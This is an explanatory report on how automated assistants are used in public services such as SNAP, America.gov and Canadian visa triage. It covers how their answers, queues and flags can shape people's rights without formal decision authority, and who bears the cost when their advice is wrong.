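# Automated help in public services: assisting without decision authority, and handing over to human staff

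## Public services, automated assistants and the people behind them

Public bodies in many countries now use automated assistants to answer questions about benefits, taxes, permits and other services. An assistant is an automated text or voice system that helps a member of the public or an official with a public service. Some assistants only point to the right web page, while others explain rules, help with a form, or look things up for the staff who handle a case. The governments that run them usually say that people still make the decisions. How meaningful that assurance is depends on the stage of a case at which the assistant is used and on whether a person takes over when it cannot help.

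### How a case moves through a public service

Most services that grant something to an individual go through similar stages: information, application, interview, decision and, if necessary, appeal. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, illustrates each stage. Federal law sets most of its rules, and state or county agencies run it.

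A case begins before the agency knows about it, when someone hears of the programme and tries to find out whether they might qualify and which papers they need. They may read a website, ask a charity or ring a call centre. Call-centre agents can explain the general rules and often look up the status of a case, but they usually have no power to approve one. Nothing at this stage changes anyone's legal position, but a wrong answer can still do lasting harm, because a person who is told they do not qualify may never apply and so have no refusal to appeal.

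When someone applies for SNAP, the agency normally has 30 days from the filing date to process the application, and a new applicant's first benefits run from that date. A form with a name, an address and a signature is enough to file, and the applicant can provide the rest later. Advice to gather every document first can therefore delay filing and cost an applicant money.

The next step is an interview, usually by phone. A caseworker goes through the household's members, income and expenses and asks for proof where the rules require it. Some caseworkers decide eligibility, while others, often in charities, only help with forms and give advice. If the applicant misses the interview, the agency may refuse the application for that reason alone. This is called a procedural denial, and the applicant may have been eligible.

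The decision is made by an official with decision authority, which is the recognised power to settle a person's legal position, for example by granting, refusing or stopping a benefit. In many SNAP offices the same official also conducts the interview, though some agencies split the work. The agency must give written notice of its decision, and a household that disagrees generally has 90 days to ask for a hearing before an official who took no part in the decision. Benefits run for a fixed period, so the household later has to renew them and repeat much of this process.

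Ana, an invented SNAP recipient, has received some cash from a relative. Her renewal notice leaves her ten days to complete an interview, and she asks an assistant what to do. Different people can answer different parts of her question. Any call-centre agent could tell her how to book the interview. Whether she has to report the gift depends on her state's reporting rules, which an adviser could explain. Only an official with decision authority can settle whether the gift reduces her benefit, which depends on the amount, whether more is likely to follow and how the rules treat it.

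Helping people without deciding for them is not new. The Los Angeles Times' *Where to Get Free, Unbiased Help With Medicare* describes California's free counsellors for Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people and some disabled people. The counsellors go through the available plans with clients, who then choose for themselves. In Ana's case, the decision is the size of a food benefit, which the agency determines. No adviser, human or automated, has the authority to make either decision.

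### Kinds of assistant

The oldest kind is the phone menu. A caller presses 1 for a new claim or 2 for a renewal, and each choice leads to a recording, another menu or a queue for an agent. Staff have written every path in advance, so the system cannot make up a rule, but it also has no path for anything its designers left out. Ana would find the option for renewals quickly but probably find nothing about gifts.

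Scripted chatbots replace the keypad with a text box. The software compares the user's words with a list of topics, picks the closest and displays the answer staff have stored for it. The wording is safe, but the software may pick the wrong topic. For example, a question about a cash gift could bring up a page on gift tax.

A language model, by contrast, is a program that composes its answers. It learns from a very large body of text to continue a passage plausibly, which alone is a poor basis for advice on benefits. Developers of public-service assistants therefore usually add software that searches a collection of official pages for passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes a reply from those passages, often with links. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, works this way. The search may still fetch the wrong page, such as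 another state's rules or last year's, or the model may omit a condition from the right one, and the reply will read as smoothly as a correct one.

How often this happens varies widely between products. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on tests of seven widely used chatbots, run by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers to questions about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date on voting questions one time in three, and OpenAI's ChatGPT one time in ten. Asked about voting in one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that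 some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the testing went through a programming interface. The testers replied that the ordinary web version had given comparable results. All seven chatbots are general consumer products, and a government assistant confined to official pages ought to do better, but if it did confidently give a deadline that was too late, the error would hurt someone like Ana.

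Voice systems add speech to any of these. Software turns the caller's words into text. A menu, script or model then produces a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. This suits people who have a phone but no internet connection, or who have difficulty reading. But the software may transcribe a name or date incorrectly, and callers cannot look back at an answer or follow a link.

Some assistants are used only by staff. A caseworker might use one to search a policy manual or summarise a file, and the applicant may not know that it exists. Because the caseworker can act on its output, a staff tool may affect a decision more directly than a chatbot on a public website does.

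What an assistant can do matters as much as how it works. Financial Express' *Trump unveils AI-powered govt portal* uses passport renewal to distinguish two kinds of help. Telling someone where to renew a passport is essentially search, whereas helping to complete the renewal requires access to identity systems, government databases and the agency's own processes. Neither kind of help includes granting the passport. Agencies have also long used eligibility software to calculate benefit amounts from the facts in a file. This report does not count that software as an assistant, even where both run on the same website, because it works out the result of a case rather than helping someone with it.

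### Why a public service is not a shop

A shopper who gets a bad answer from a retailer's chatbot can buy elsewhere, and the retailer loses a sale. Ana cannot get SNAP from anyone else, and if she gives up, her agency loses no revenue and the programme may even spend less. The agency therefore has little or no commercial pressure to notice unhappy users, so the pressure has to come from law, audits, published measurements and complaints.

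Unlike a shopper, Ana also has a legal right to the benefit if she meets the conditions, and an official may not turn her away because her case is awkward or slow. A misleading answer can therefore deprive her of a benefit the state already owes her.

Deadlines rarely move because a website failed. HPPR's *New ACA identity checks delay health insurance enrollment* (2026) describes a current case in the marketplaces for individual health insurance that the Affordable Care Act (ACA) created. People who want cover from 1 January 2027 have to enrol by 15 December 2026. Advocacy groups and insurance brokers say new identity checks are so slow that online sessions time out and applicants have to start again, and that some give up. Leaders of eleven brokerage firms wrote that a link expires or the screen fails to confirm who the client is, and "neither of us can see why". Brokers earn money from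 enrolments, and the letters contain no count of the people who gave up, so the size of the problem is uncertain. These applicants had a human helper throughout, but the helper could neither see the fault nor fix it. Someone who takes over a case needs access to the system and the power to correct problems.

Users of public services also differ from shoppers. Many of the people who depend most on a public service have little free time during office hours, speak the official language as a second language, or share a phone with a small data allowance. An agency must also serve people who find its website difficult to use.

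Public policy scholars call the effort all this takes administrative burden. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018), which made the term widely known, divides it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. For Ana, finding out whether the gift matters is a learning cost, while finding an hour for the interview and a record of the payment is a compliance cost. Her worry that someone will accuse her of hiding income is a psychological cost, and it may be what keeps her from asking. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026) cites a White House estimate that Americans spend 10 billion hours a year on federal paperwork, or roughly 30 hours per resident. A figure in hours misses the people who gave up early, though the burden may have fallen hardest on them.

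Some of this burden is useful. The ACA identity checks followed the removal of 760,000 enrollees whose plans federal officials had flagged as potentially fraudulent, and officials said that some of them had been signed up without their consent. Better checks protect those people and public money, but some of the burden falls on eligible applicants. An assistant can make the rules much easier to find, but users still face the same interview, documents and deadline, and they also have to check the assistant's answer.

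Work that starts from these problems is called public-interest technology. Tara Dawson McGuinness and Hana Schank, in *Power to the Public* (2021), describe it as the use of design, data and delivery for the public good. Besides software, the term covers a shorter form or a better-timed letter if it gets people what the law promises them. The wider trade in technology for governments is different, since a vendor can sell an agency a chatbot that reduces the number of calls but leaves callers no better off. Public-interest technology is judged by whether Ana kept the benefit she was entitled to.

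### Three launches in 2026

South Africa's Department of Public Service and Administration launched its Batho Pele chatbot on 31 July 2026. The name means "people first" and comes from the country's long-standing principles for public service. A TimesLIVE article paid for by the department quotes the minister, Inkosi Mzamo Buthelezi, as saying, "This chatbot does not make decisions." Members of the public can use it, but it mainly serves civil servants in management and corporate services who need to find circulars, policies and legislation. It runs on Meta's Llama models and is planned to work in nine of the country's official languages. The minister's promise is easy to keep at present, because few questions about circulars settle anyone's rights. Buthelezi also spoke of extending the system to frontline services, including the South African Social Security Agency, which pays social grants,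 where the promise would be much harder to keep.

Singapore followed in August with a public trial (beta) version of a chatbot for official information. According to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026), two government bodies, GovTech Singapore and the Public Service Division, said that the chatbot does not replace helplines or the officers who speak with the public. This assurance differs from the South African one, because a system that takes no decisions may still be the only thing a caller reaches, and officials may follow a machine's advice even when a helpline is well staffed.

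The White House opened America.gov, the largest of the three launches, on 29 September 2026. Scribner (2026) reports in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that the National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site and that the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the federal government, operates it. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok generate the answers, which draw on about 29,000 government websites and link to the original pages. Users don't need an account. Oberoi (2026) explains in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that people can type a question, speak it in English, Spanish or French, or upload a PDF of an agency's letter and ask about that. The assistant can guide them through an application but cannot file it.

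President Trump signed an executive order on the platform the same day. FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* quotes the order, which makes America.gov "the single point of entry for Americans to access covered services online". Covered services are those that the public can use or apply for online and that have more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing and some defence and intelligence services. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* adds that agencies keep control of their own records and their statutory responsibilities, and that the existing telephone, postal and in-person channels remain. A companion order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", so American official documents about assistants may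 now use the new terms.

Sources differ on when the next step will happen. Scribner and Oberoi, both citing the site, say forms, applications and renewals will come in 2027, and Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, gave FedScoop the same date. ExecutiveGov reports that Medicare enrolment and passport renewal will move to the platform before the end of 2026. For most services, 2027 looks more likely, because the White House budget office has until late December just to issue its instructions to agencies.

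Early users quickly found the chatbot's limits. When Scribner tried one of the site's suggested questions, on how to invest in a child's future, the chatbot declined to give investment, tax or legal advice, then listed some things families typically do. A writer for the conservative outlet Blaze News, in *Taxes, licenses, benefits* (2026), found the site useful for checklists but weak on matters that vary by state. For example, it could not give a definite answer on which states require a Social Security number to renew a driving licence.

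That weakness affects cases like Ana's, because states run SNAP. She could upload her renewal notice to America.gov and ask what it means, and she might well get a clear explanation and a link to her state's website. FedScoop and Oberoi describe this kind of help, and neither mentions any way for the chat to pass a person's case to an official. She would have to reach her state or county agency for the interview and for a ruling on the gift, but the executive order's promise to keep phone lines and offices open binds only federal agencies.

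## What it means to assist without authority

An assistant that never rules on a claim may still determine what happens to someone, by marking a file as closed or giving an answer that the agency then has to honour. A promise that a chatbot makes no decisions, like the one South Africa's minister gave for Batho Pele, therefore covers only one kind of power. Distinguishing assistance from authority requires separating four powers that the word "decision" tends to blur together.

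### Four powers

The most familiar kind of authority is decision authority, the power to decide a case. Whoever settles one part of a case, such as whether an applicant's income is low enough to qualify, also has this authority if the official who finishes the case takes that part as given.

Staff have the power to bind an agency if the agency must honour what they say. Most call-centre staff lack this power. If one of them tells Ana that her relative's gift will not count, the official who handles her renewal can usually still count it. Her belief that the call-centre worker spoke for the agency reflects apparent authority, the impression that an answer is official and safe to rely on.

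Making entries in official records is a separate power. It includes submitting a form, changing an address and noting that someone missed an interview. Where a missed interview leads to a procedural denial, even a clerical-looking note that Ana did not answer the phone can end her benefit without anyone considering whether she qualifies.

Finally, there is the power to control access to people or procedures. It determines whether a caller reaches staff, whether a website shows the button for requesting a hearing, and how long a file waits before someone opens it.

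Offices routinely give these powers to different people. A doctor's receptionist controls access to the doctor but has no say in the diagnosis. Software can also hold one power without the others, so an assistant lacks authority only if it holds none of the four, formally or in practice. It holds a power formally when a law, regulation or official delegation grants it. It holds a power in practice, which is called de facto authority, when people follow its output without checking or cannot get past the assistant.

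A simple test for de facto authority is whether an official who can correct a wrong output would normally notice it before it harmed the person concerned. If not, the system holds the authority in practice, even if the rules assign the decision to an official.

Many useful systems will fail some part of this demanding definition. America.gov came close to meeting it at its launch, because it cannot file an application and federal phone lines and offices stay open. If those lines became so slow that callers gave up, the site would start to control access, even if the executive order had not changed.

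### How much a machine does and who answers for it

Engineers have long graded automation by how much of a task the machine performs. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978, and Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens developed it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself and tells the person less and less, until at level 10 it ignores the person. The 2000 paper applies the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a system can score high on one of these and low on another.

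A higher level on the scale does not mean more authority. A program that texts every SNAP recipient a reminder the day before an interview is at level 7 or above because it acts without human approval, yet it has none of the four powers. A tool that suggests a refusal to an official who has two minutes for each file is only at level 4, but its suggestion may well decide the case. The scale measures what the machine does and leaves out who is accountable for a wrong outcome.

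"Human in the loop" is a vaguer term, meaning only that a person takes part at some point. That person may or may not see the evidence, have time to read it or be allowed to depart from the machine's output. "Decision support" describes what an output is for, so a risk score is still decision support even in an office that always follows it. Legal definitions of an automated decision often depend on how much a person contributed.

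*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with authority, using three categories. In government through algorithms, software is a tool under direct supervision. Government with algorithms is a partnership, and in government by algorithms, the machine does much of the deciding while people supervise. These categories describe an arrangement as a whole, though. A phone assistant could have no part in the decision on Ana's renewal and still completely control whether she speaks to anyone about it.

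### Hard cases

Suppose that software fills in Ana's renewal form from last year's file. If she can see and change every entry and sends the form herself, the software saves her typing but has no power. Last year's file doesn't include a gift she has since received, so the software enters zero under "other income". Applicants sign SNAP forms under penalty of perjury, so if Ana overlooks the zero, it becomes her own false statement. The zero is a bad default, but not an exercise of authority. Asking her directly about recent gifts would be safer than filling in a figure. If the software submits the form without her approval, it acts in official records. If the form won't let her continue until she picks an income category, and none fits a one-off gift, it controls her access to the procedure.

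Ranking a queue can also affect who gets help, even if the system removes nobody from it. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, presents a model for planning which households should receive humanitarian aid first. The system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. People set the weights, can veto its proposals and can ask why a household is placed where it is. Nowak tested the planner on 400,000 invented households with a budget of $12 million. Of these, 272,508 could not cover their basic needs, and the plan reached 109,650 of them. The other 162,858 would get nothing unless a reviewer changed the plan, although the system had rejected nobody.

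AllotNet gives each household a moral score meant to reflect how people judge need, but its ordering also meant that only 384 of the 1,000 households with the best scores received a plan, a result few reviewers would have chosen. The planner ranks each pairing of a household and an aid package by how much welfare each dollar buys. Large households cost more to help, and the formula gives them no extra credit for their size. One household that ranked 281st on the moral score and could cover less than 3% of its basic needs received nothing, while another that ranked 221,544th and had a small shortfall received $5.90 a month. The households are synthetic, so these numbers don't estimate what would happen to real families, but Nowak uses them to show that a system can follow the rule exactly while the order of its queue determines who gets help.

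Whether a ranking carries authority depends largely on whether officials reach the end of the queue in time. Everyone who qualifies for SNAP is entitled to it, so a low place normally means Ana waits longer. If staff handle every renewal before the old benefit period ends, the ranking only helps them organise their work. If the money or the working day runs out first, the people at the bottom have in effect been refused. The AllotNet rule usefully stops the machine from deciding cases, but the machine still controls access unless reviewers can and do reorder the queue.

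A fraud flag both ranks a case and implies an accusation. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) launched the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool in 2023. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, the tool looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed an attempt to misuse a programme, for example with fraudulent documents. IRCC uses these patterns to select new applications for further checks. Officers who decide individual applications do not receive the tool's output directly, and a two-step human process guards against refusals based only on a flag.

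This arrangement makes an officer less likely to mistake a statistical suspicion for a fact about the applicant, but the extra checks still take time. In a benefits agency, the consequences of those checks could be much worse. If the agency froze Ana's payments whenever a program flagged her case, the program would have the power to stop her benefit for as long as the investigation lasted. A flag remains assistance if payments continue while an official reviews the file and someone removes the flag when the official finds nothing wrong.

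Canada also uses grant-only automation, in which a tool approves straightforward cases and sends all others to a person. IRCC began using such tools in 2018 for some visitor visa applications from China and India, and extended them to all other countries in 2022. None of its tools can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. A related tool handles visitor records, which let people already in Canada stay longer. According to IRCC (2022), this tool can decide that an applicant is eligible, but an officer then decides whether the person is still admissible to Canada and makes the final decision.

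By the definition above, these tools have authority, because deciding eligibility is part of deciding the case. Canada's immigration statute expressly permits automated systems to make decisions. The tools can only approve, which protects applicants, since someone who is approved has nothing to appeal. But a wrong approval can still do harm. American agencies can generally reclaim SNAP overpayments even when the agency made the mistake, so an automatic approval that overlooked Ana's gift might leave her with a debt.

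Applicants who are not approved automatically present a harder problem. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application, and argues that a high-risk label makes them look for reasons to refuse. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says that applicants have no formal way to challenge the label and no simple note in their records showing whether automated sorting played a part. The department replied that its tools work under human oversight and do not make or alter decisions, and that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. The claim that the tools make no decisions is hard to reconcile with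 the department's description of the visitor-record tool.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official impact assessment of the visa system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Applicants were trying to work out the criteria from one another's results, and they found waiting seriously harmful in itself. Delays disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers, while the department's assessment rated the impact as moderate and reversible at most. People with visa trouble are probably more likely to post about it, and the posts cannot show that automated sorting caused any particular delay. New Canadian Media reports that no independent review has examined whether the sorting produces uneven results. Much depends on how the agency uses the time saved. Everyone may gain if officers spend it on the cases the program could not approve, but if the agency cuts staff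 instead, the remaining applicants may wait longer than before.

In the last case, Ana has ten days to do her interview and calls on the ninth. An assistant answers, fails to find her case number and offers to explain the renewal rules. When she asks for a person, it repeats the offer. After her third attempt the call ends, and two days later the agency closes her case because she missed the interview. She loses her benefit because the assistant controlled access to the only people who could help her, even though it did not rule on her eligibility, tell her anything false or change her file.

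A handoff, in which the assistant passes her case to a human who takes responsibility for it, would have left that power with the staff, as would a second phone number that someone answers. An assistant may reasonably try to deal with a question first, provided the caller can insist on being put through.

### The argument for withholding authority

The case for keeping these powers with people is that a decision about someone's rights needs a person who answers for it, reasons that the person affected can challenge, and room for facts that the rules did not foresee.

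Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that a person must be answerable for decisions. They say accountability works only on someone who responds to penalties. Officials care about their rank, income and liberty, so the threat of losing these can influence what they do, and a chain of superiors connects them to elected politicians. Software has nothing comparable to lose, so if an agency treats it as the author of a decision, responsibility can disappear into what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink".

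Critics can reply that responsibility was getting lost in public offices long before they had AI. Schmitz and Bryson themselves describe a bargain, taken from the political scientists Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge, in which civil servants accept limits on their discretion in return for job security and diffused responsibility. An applicant whose file got two minutes from an officer she will never meet has little sense that anyone is answerable to her.

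The reply is right that a signature guarantees very little. It also exposes a gap in the argument, because a person can answer for a system without handling each case, although this does not make the software itself answerable. The head of a tax office, for example, answers for its calculation software without checking every sum. Schmitz and Bryson accept AI in public administration if human lines of accountability stay clear, if staff can verify that the system works, and if it does not weaken the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its long-term ability to serve the public. The premise therefore supports having a person who answers for every outcome and has the power to change it, but it does not by itself require a human to decide every case.

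Some legal scholars support the premise about reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats reason-giving, public participation and review as requirements equal to accuracy and efficiency, because citizens accept an agency's authority partly on these grounds. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that people may get neither notice of an automated decision nor a chance to contest it. It calls for institutional separation between the AI system that makes an initial decision and the body that reviews it. Without that separation, an appeal may only repeat the original mistake.

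But writing careful reasons takes staff time, so applicants wait longer. A family without groceries would sensibly prefer an unexplained approval today to a well-argued one next month. Human refusals don't always contain useful reasons either. Cassandra Fultz, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that she routinely sees refusals that state only that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay" and ignore the evidence. Canada's Supreme Court requires more than this kind of boilerplate.

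The objection from delay is strong for approvals and much weaker for refusals. People who are granted a benefit rarely need to know why, but people who are refused quickly and without explanation may spend weeks finding out what to appeal against. This is the best argument for automation that can grant benefits but not refuse them. The reliability of the reasons also depends on the software that produces them. A program with fixed rules can report the rule it applied, whereas a language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

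Discretion matters because no set of instructions can cover every situation. Ana's money might be a gift, a loan or the first of several payments, and somebody has to work out which. Schmitz and Bryson draw on Michael Lipsky's work on front-line officials, who must constantly interpret incomplete or conflicting rules. They also cite the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another. One model used in every office would remove much of that variety and might repeat the same misjudgement everywhere.

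The opposing argument is that discretion allows prejudice and inconsistency, while a machine may be more accurate and treats similar cases the same way. A Canadian parliamentary committee examined study-permit approval rates for French-speaking African applicants, which had fallen as low as 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. Participants in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) described automated decisions as efficient, objective and well suited to tasks with clear requirements, but people can be wrong about how objective a system is.

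Accuracy measurements don't clearly favour either side. Nowak cites Togo's Novissi programme, which used mobile-phone data to identify poor households for cash aid. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53% of the households it was supposed to reach. That was slightly better than choosing recipients by area, the government's available alternative, which would have missed between 55% and 67%. A formula using detailed household data would have done clearly better, missing about 37%, but Togo had no register containing the data. The comparison did not include officials examining individual files, so it cannot settle whether discretion helps.

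Consistency is most valuable in clear cases and discretion in unusual ones, which suggests having a program help with the clear cases and pass the unusual ones to staff. But the program has to detect an unusual case before it can pass it on. If Ana's form has no field for a gift, her case will look ordinary.

### Why people feel they lose control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people react when governments delegate work to AI. They used principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully supervise. They treated the public as the ultimate principal and AI as an unusual agent, which has no interests of its own but can still depart from what the public wants. Delegating work to such an agent creates three problems. People may be unable to assess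 how the system reaches its results. The state may become too dependent on the system to take the work back. And people may have no effective way to contest what it does.

In the experiment, 1,198 people in the United Kingdom each read three short scenarios, one about tax returns, one about welfare benefits and one about bail. Each scenario appeared at random in one of five versions. In one version, people did the work, with delays and errors. In another, AI did it faster and more cheaply. The other three described the same benefits of AI and added a paragraph about one of the problems. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of lost control from 1 to 7. The questions about control were whether the country was losing control of important government decisions, and whether anonymous forces were making decisions that affected the participant's life.

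When participants read only about the benefits of AI, average trust rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but the sense of lost control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.50. Among participants who also read about one of the problems, the sense of lost control was much higher, between 5.36 and 5.43, and trust was lower than in the all-human version. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

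In the welfare version of the contestability scenario, the automated system comes closest to having de facto authority. A human supervisor officially approves every benefit decision, but after staff cuts the remaining officers approve most of them with little scrutiny, and the first stage of appeal is also automated. This arrangement raised participants' sense of lost control by 1.14 points compared with the all-human welfare scenario. The supervisor's formal approval evidently did not reassure participants once they knew how little it involved.

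Some of the welfare results are less certain than the overall averages. Wuttke and colleagues describe the loss of control from beneficial AI as robust in all three areas, but for welfare alone the increase was 0.23 points, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. The fall in trust among people who read the welfare contestability scenario was not statistically significant. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the participants came from an online panel rather than a random sample. The experiment also had no version in which human officials approve one another's decisions without scrutiny and obstruct appeals, so it cannot separate dislike of AI from dislike of an unaccountable office.

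The tax scenario is the most relevant to assistants. In the version that mentioned only benefits, the AI did a first check of each return for missing fields, implausible entries and typing errors, which is close to what a form-filling assistant does. The sense of lost control still rose by 0.35 points. Some people may therefore feel less in control even if an agency gives its assistant none of the four powers.

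## When people take an assistant's answer as official

People may act on an assistant's answers even if it has none of the four powers. If Ana asks whether she must report her relative's gift and the assistant answers that she doesn't have to, she will probably leave it off her renewal form. She would be relying on the assistant's apparent authority, since the official who handles the renewal still has full decision authority and the agency can truthfully say that its assistant only gives information.

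In commercial law, the same phrase has a legal consequence. If a company leads customers to believe that someone may speak for it, a court can hold the company to what that person agrees to. This rule mostly doesn't apply to government agencies in the United States, so Ana can act on an assistant's answer without the agency being obliged to honor it.

### Why an answer looks official

People take an assistant's answer as official partly because it carries the agency's name. In 2019 USAGov, the US government's general information service, watched nine people try its new chatbot for questions about scams. Most preferred the plain name "USAGov Chatbot", partly because they thought a human name would mislead people and a "cute" one would make a government service less credible. Nine people are too few to show how common this view is. The plain name is honest, but it also lends the government's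 credibility to wrong answers.

The assistant's wording also leads people to take its answers as official. A call-centre worker who is unsure may hesitate or put the caller on hold to ask a colleague, and the caller notices. A language model's prose is smooth whether or not the answer is reliable, so the reader gets no such clue.

Simplified rules are harder to notice. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied automated legal guidance, their term for chatbots, virtual assistants and similar tools that explain the law to the public. They surveyed such tools across the US federal government, examined the most advanced ones closely and interviewed the officials responsible for them. Emma, the immigration service's assistant, had already answered more than 35 million enquiries from 11 million users. The tools sometimes presented unsettled law as settled, added the agency's own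 interpretation or left out exceptions.

In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word to mean a clear, simple explanation of law that neither points out the law's complexity nor reduces it. For example, they asked Aidan, the federal student aid assistant, how to discharge a student loan, and it listed several circumstances, including a school's closure, permanent disability and bankruptcy. Bankruptcy can discharge a student loan, but the borrower generally also has to show that repayment would cause undue hardship, which is a separate and difficult step. A careful reader who opened the linked article would have found only the same information.

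An assistant could mislead Ana in the same way. SNAP rules exclude income that is too irregular to predict, but only up to $30 a quarter. If the assistant summarized that rule as "Small gifts do not count," the answer would be clear but wrong for someone who had received $100.

Agencies have good reasons to simplify, since federal law requires them to write clearly and few applicants will read a regulation. Leaflets and call-centre staff leave things out too, and Blank and Osofsky accept that automated guidance is not uniquely flawed. But a simplified answer may leave out the condition that matters to a particular reader, who has no way of knowing that it exists.

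A reader who suspects a mistake needs an affordable way to check. Most people have no lawyer to consult, which is why Blank and Osofsky call official explanations "practically binding". They can phone the agency instead, but this may take a long time. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) found that callers to the tax agency waited an average of 31 minutes for an agent in the 2024–25 financial year. The phone system sent another 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent.

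### Who pays for a wrong answer

Officials told Blank and Osofsky that the information from their agencies' tools was correct, but also that people did not or could not rely on it. These positions are hard to reconcile, since an agency that tells people how the law applies to them presumably expects them to act on what it says. If the answer is wrong, either the agency or the person who followed the answer bears the loss.

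In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that a traveller could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

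In the United States, wrong advice from a government employee does not entitle someone to a payment that Congress has not authorised. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder on a disability pension asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an outdated rule. He took on extra work, exceeded the current limit and lost six months of payments. He argued for estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably relied on it. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorised.

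Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, trace the rule to concerns that public money would be spent on errors and that courts would make payments Congress had not approved. In 1997 a federal appeals court held the tax authorities to a long series of misleading statements, but claimants elsewhere have almost never won on the same grounds. Ho and colleagues knew of no American estoppel case about a government chatbot and expected courts to reject one.

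The Supreme Court also worried that agencies would give less advice if they were liable for it. This concern is serious because many people have no other source of help. The argument about cost is weaker because, as Ho and colleagues point out, Congress already accepts large and unpredictable bills when government employees injure people or damage property. The present rule also places the loss on applicants, who usually know less about the law than the agency and have less money to absorb a mistake.

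The two cases come from different countries and involve different types of defendant, so *Moffatt* does not establish that a Canadian public agency would have to honour its chatbot's answers. But they show how much the result can depend on who gave the advice.

Suppose Ana's gift was the first of five monthly payments of $200, and the assistant had told her she need not report any of them. In a simple case, SNAP reduces the benefit by 30 cents for each extra dollar of countable income, so she would have received $300 too much. She would have to repay it despite the official advice. Agencies usually recover such debts by withholding $10 or 10% of the monthly benefit, whichever is more. If she received $200 a month, she would lose $20 a month for 15 months. Officials might also ask whether she had hidden the income deliberately, and a finding that she had could disqualify her from SNAP for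 a year. A copy of the conversation would help her show that she made an honest mistake, but if the chat was anonymous and she saved nothing, she would have little proof.

The opposite error could cost her more. If the assistant said that the gift disqualified her, she might not renew. She could apply again after discovering the mistake, but she would normally get nothing for the months in between. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee had wrongly told a woman that she was ineligible, so she delayed applying. The Supreme Court refused to award her benefits for the months she had missed.

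### How often answers are wrong

The Canadian audit tested people and a chatbot. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls to the tax agency's contact centres and asked general questions about tax and benefits. They also reviewed a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from the public, 51 in each area. The table gives the share of accurate answers.

| Area | Auditors' test calls | Recorded calls: general questions | Recorded calls: questions about the caller's own account |
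|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The 17% figure attracted the most attention, but it does not describe an average call, because general questions made up only about a fifth of the calls that staff answered. Many of the others were about simpler matters, such as access to an online account. The percentages in the middle column are rough, since they are probably based on about ten calls in each area. Even so, people who asked staff how the tax rules worked ran a substantial risk of getting a wrong answer.

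The agency gave staff little incentive to improve. Accuracy and completeness together made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule made up 45%. When the agency's reviewers found that a caller had received wrong information, the auditors saw no action to correct it, which left the caller to discover the mistake.

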